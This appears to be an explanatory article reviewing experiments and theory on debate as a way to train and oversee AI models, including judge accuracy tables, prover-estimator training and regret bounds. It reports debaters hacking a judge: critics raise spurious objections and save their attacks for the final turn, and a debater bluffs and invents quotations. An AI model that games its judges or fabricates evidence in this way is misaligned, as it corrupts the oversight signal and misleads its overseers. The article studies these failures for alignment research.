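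If Bob wins whatever Alice says, her true and false answers both get zero reward, so training doesn't favor the true ones. A word limit restores the difference in reward, but it may also prevent Bob from explaining a flaw that takes 300 words to explain, so Alice could do better by choosing an answer with such a flaw. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

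Wells and colleagues worked on a similar experiment at the same time, with a different mix of results. According to the DeepMind team, the proposer in that experiment became more accurate, while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. In the longer version of the protocol, the critic learned to agree with the proposal at first, then attack it in its last message, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge came to reject many correct solutions.

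A judge who is getting worse can still train a better proposer. Suppose, for example, that 70% of Alice's solutions are correct and that Bob's attacks become harsher during training.

| Stage of training | Judge accepts correct solutions | Judge accepts wrong solutions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 40% | 74% |
| Late | 20% | 5% | 42.5% |

Late in training, the judge is less accurate than a coin toss. But a correct solution still has a 20% chance of winning and a wrong one only 5%, so Alice does better by being right. That advantage has fallen from 40 percentage points to 15, which weakens the training signal without reversing it. In this kind of debate, the equilibrium answer is true as long as correct solutions win against Bob's best attack more often than wrong ones do. If the critic became so persuasive that both chances fell to zero, Alice would have no reason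 to prefer the truth.

The DeepMind team attributes part of the difference between the experiments to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' debaters could already solve most of theirs, and the team thinks this is why they were handicapped with a reasoning limit of 768 tokens, or word fragments. The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the DeepMind critic also took over until the word limits stopped it. Neither experiment supports training an unrestricted critic against a weak judge.

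### Weaker judges and fixed critics

To see whether more debate could make up for a weaker judge, the DeepMind team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Under protocol A, Alice quickly learned to hack this judge. Adding a critique slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal slowed it more. With the rebuttal, Alice became almost as accurate as under AB with the normal judge.

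The debate was unpleasant to read. Bob bluffed, invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote in capital letters, and Alice answered with bold type and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, possibly because Alice could point out an invented quotation, which sent the judge back to what she had written. With the weakened judge, the team also told Bob to mislead. His inventions won debates, so training didn't correct them, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as when Bob had normal instructions.

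In DeepMind's preliminary runs, training Alice against a fixed critic did no better than protocol A. The team concludes that training both debaters together is essential, but the fixed critics were separate models that may have been worse at the task. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N study had found almost no benefit from optimising the critic. Both findings can be right, because if Alice learns a trick during training that works on every problem, only a critic that also learns can adapt to it.

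Other ways of improving the reward without a second debater failed. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. So the benefit of debate probably didn't come just from making solutions easier to compare or read.

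### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train debaters for prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The questions were about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and larger AI models provided the correct verdicts on sub-claims.

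Bob's training minimised the Brier score, the squared difference between his estimate and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Always estimating 50% gives a score of 0.25, and perfect estimates give 0. Alice earned rewards for finding sub-claims that Bob had misjudged and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct final answers.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his Brier score varied widely without improving steadily. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her KL divergence, a measure of how far her output probabilities had moved from those of the original model, was almost flat. Using models with three and eight billion parameters didn't solve the problem, and Alice's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, her sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates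 were all near 50% even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou describe this as convergence to degenerate strategies and attribute it to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. Their data support the simpler reading that Alice hardly changed. Training updated her only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gave her at most 20 updates, and the flat KL divergence shows that they had little effect. She therefore didn't converge on a bad equilibrium, and the experiment didn't test whether training can reach the good one.

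The limitations listed in the paper support the same conclusion. They include small models, shallow debates and no tests with obfuscated arguments. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts can't make the stable arguments that the theorems assume. The runs with larger models make it less likely that size is the whole explanation, but eight billion parameters is still small, and the run at that size took four days for 120 iterations.

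The rewards also differed from those in the theory, where Bob loses whatever Alice gains and the judge checks only the last claim. Guan and Hou gave Bob a separate score based on correct labels for the sub-claims, so the game was no longer zero-sum. Those labels should have made his task easier than that of the theoretical estimator, who must learn from the outcomes of debates. His failure therefore suggests that estimating probabilities for claims in ordinary language is hard. But since Alice's reward also depended directly on correct answers, even a successful run wouldn't have shown that the debate game alone leads to the truth. The experiment tested whether small models can learn the two roles with extra help, but it didn't test the predicted equilibrium.

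### Can debaters learn what the judge will accept?

Most theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to every argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. In each round, Alice answers a new question, she and Bob argue, and both see the verdict but never the correct answer. The measure of success is how many wrong answers Alice gives over all the rounds.

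In one example, the debaters argue the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. Suppose Alice can cite either a lease or a letter. One document leads the judge to the true answer whatever Bob says. If she cites the other, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob gives. Alice doesn't know the true answer or which document is decisive, so she picks one of the four combinations of answer and document at random and keeps it until she loses.

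If Bob agrees with everything, there is a 25% chance that Alice starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive document. She then wins every round, so she never finds out that she is wrong. On average, at least a quarter of her answers are false, however long the training lasts. If Bob always contradicts her, every combination of answer and document except the right one loses, and she finds it after an average of 1.5 losses.

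Bob's agreement can look optimal if we judge his strategy by its worst-case losses. In the worst case, Alice has the truth and the decisive document from the start, so Bob loses every round whatever he does and all his strategies tie. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure Bob's regret, which here means his losses minus the rounds that he couldn't have won. Alice's regret is simply her number of losses. They prove that

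Alice's wrong answers ≤ Alice's regret + Bob's regret

In the proof, Alice's answer must be true in any round that Bob couldn't have won, so all her wrong answers come from rounds he could have won. One debater loses each of those rounds, and the loss counts towards that debater's regret.

The inequality is useful only if both regrets can be small. In another example, the debaters know that the answer to every question except one, e, is "no". The answer to e is unknown, but any debate about it reveals the truth. On each of the other questions, Bob can defeat one of Alice's two possible arguments, and she can't tell which from what she has seen. She therefore loses half of these debates even though her answers are right. Lechner and colleagues show that opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can give wrong answers half the time, whereas cooperating debaters make at most one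 mistake.

They take this as a reason to explore training with cooperating debaters. But the gap depends on how weak the worst-case standard is. The standard doesn't require Alice to learn the answer to question e, because she can't avoid losing half the rounds if all the questions are difficult, and tossing a coin every time she meets e doesn't make that worst case any worse. A debater that also tried to win the debates it actually had would learn the answer after one verdict, so competition doesn't prevent Alice from learning.

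For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues find exactly how many mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes in the worst case. They call this number the debate learning dimension, and it comes from a tree of possible histories. Each branch records an answer, the arguments and a verdict, and the tree fixes which question comes next. The dimension is

max over trees of [ min over paths of ( max over possible truths of the number of wrong answers ) ]

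"Possible truths" are the sets of correct answers that fit all the verdicts on a path. The debaters choose the path that limits their mistakes, while the environment chooses the tree that causes the most. If no largest value exists, the first maximum becomes a least upper bound. In the example with question e, the dimension is 1. If the dimension is infinite, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a finite number of mistakes, however good the training method is. If it is finite, learning is possible in principle, but gradient descent may still fail.

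The results also show how much damage a few wrong verdicts can do. Suppose the same answer is correct for every question, and on each question exactly one of four combinations of arguments fools the judge. If the judge makes no other errors, cooperating debaters can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average, even over an endless run. But if the judge can also give k wrong verdicts, the debaters may make at least 1.5k mistakes. Debaters who choose their arguments at random normally get a correct verdict three times in four. If the judge gives the false answer in a third of the early debates regardless of the arguments, this falls to ¾ × ⅔ = ½, and the verdicts are no more informative than a coin toss.

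In that example, the same number of wrong verdicts would do little harm if they were spread over a much longer run, because most verdicts would still favour the truth. This fits Buhl and colleagues' expectation that random errors average out during training but systematic ones don't. Wrong verdicts do more harm with other sets of judges. For every dimension d, Lechner and colleagues construct a set in which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, and they give a randomised strategy that never makes more than 16kd mistakes on average. If one verdict in 1,000 is wrong and d is 10, this limit allows up to 16% of answers to be wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every answer, the error rate would eventually approach 0.1%.
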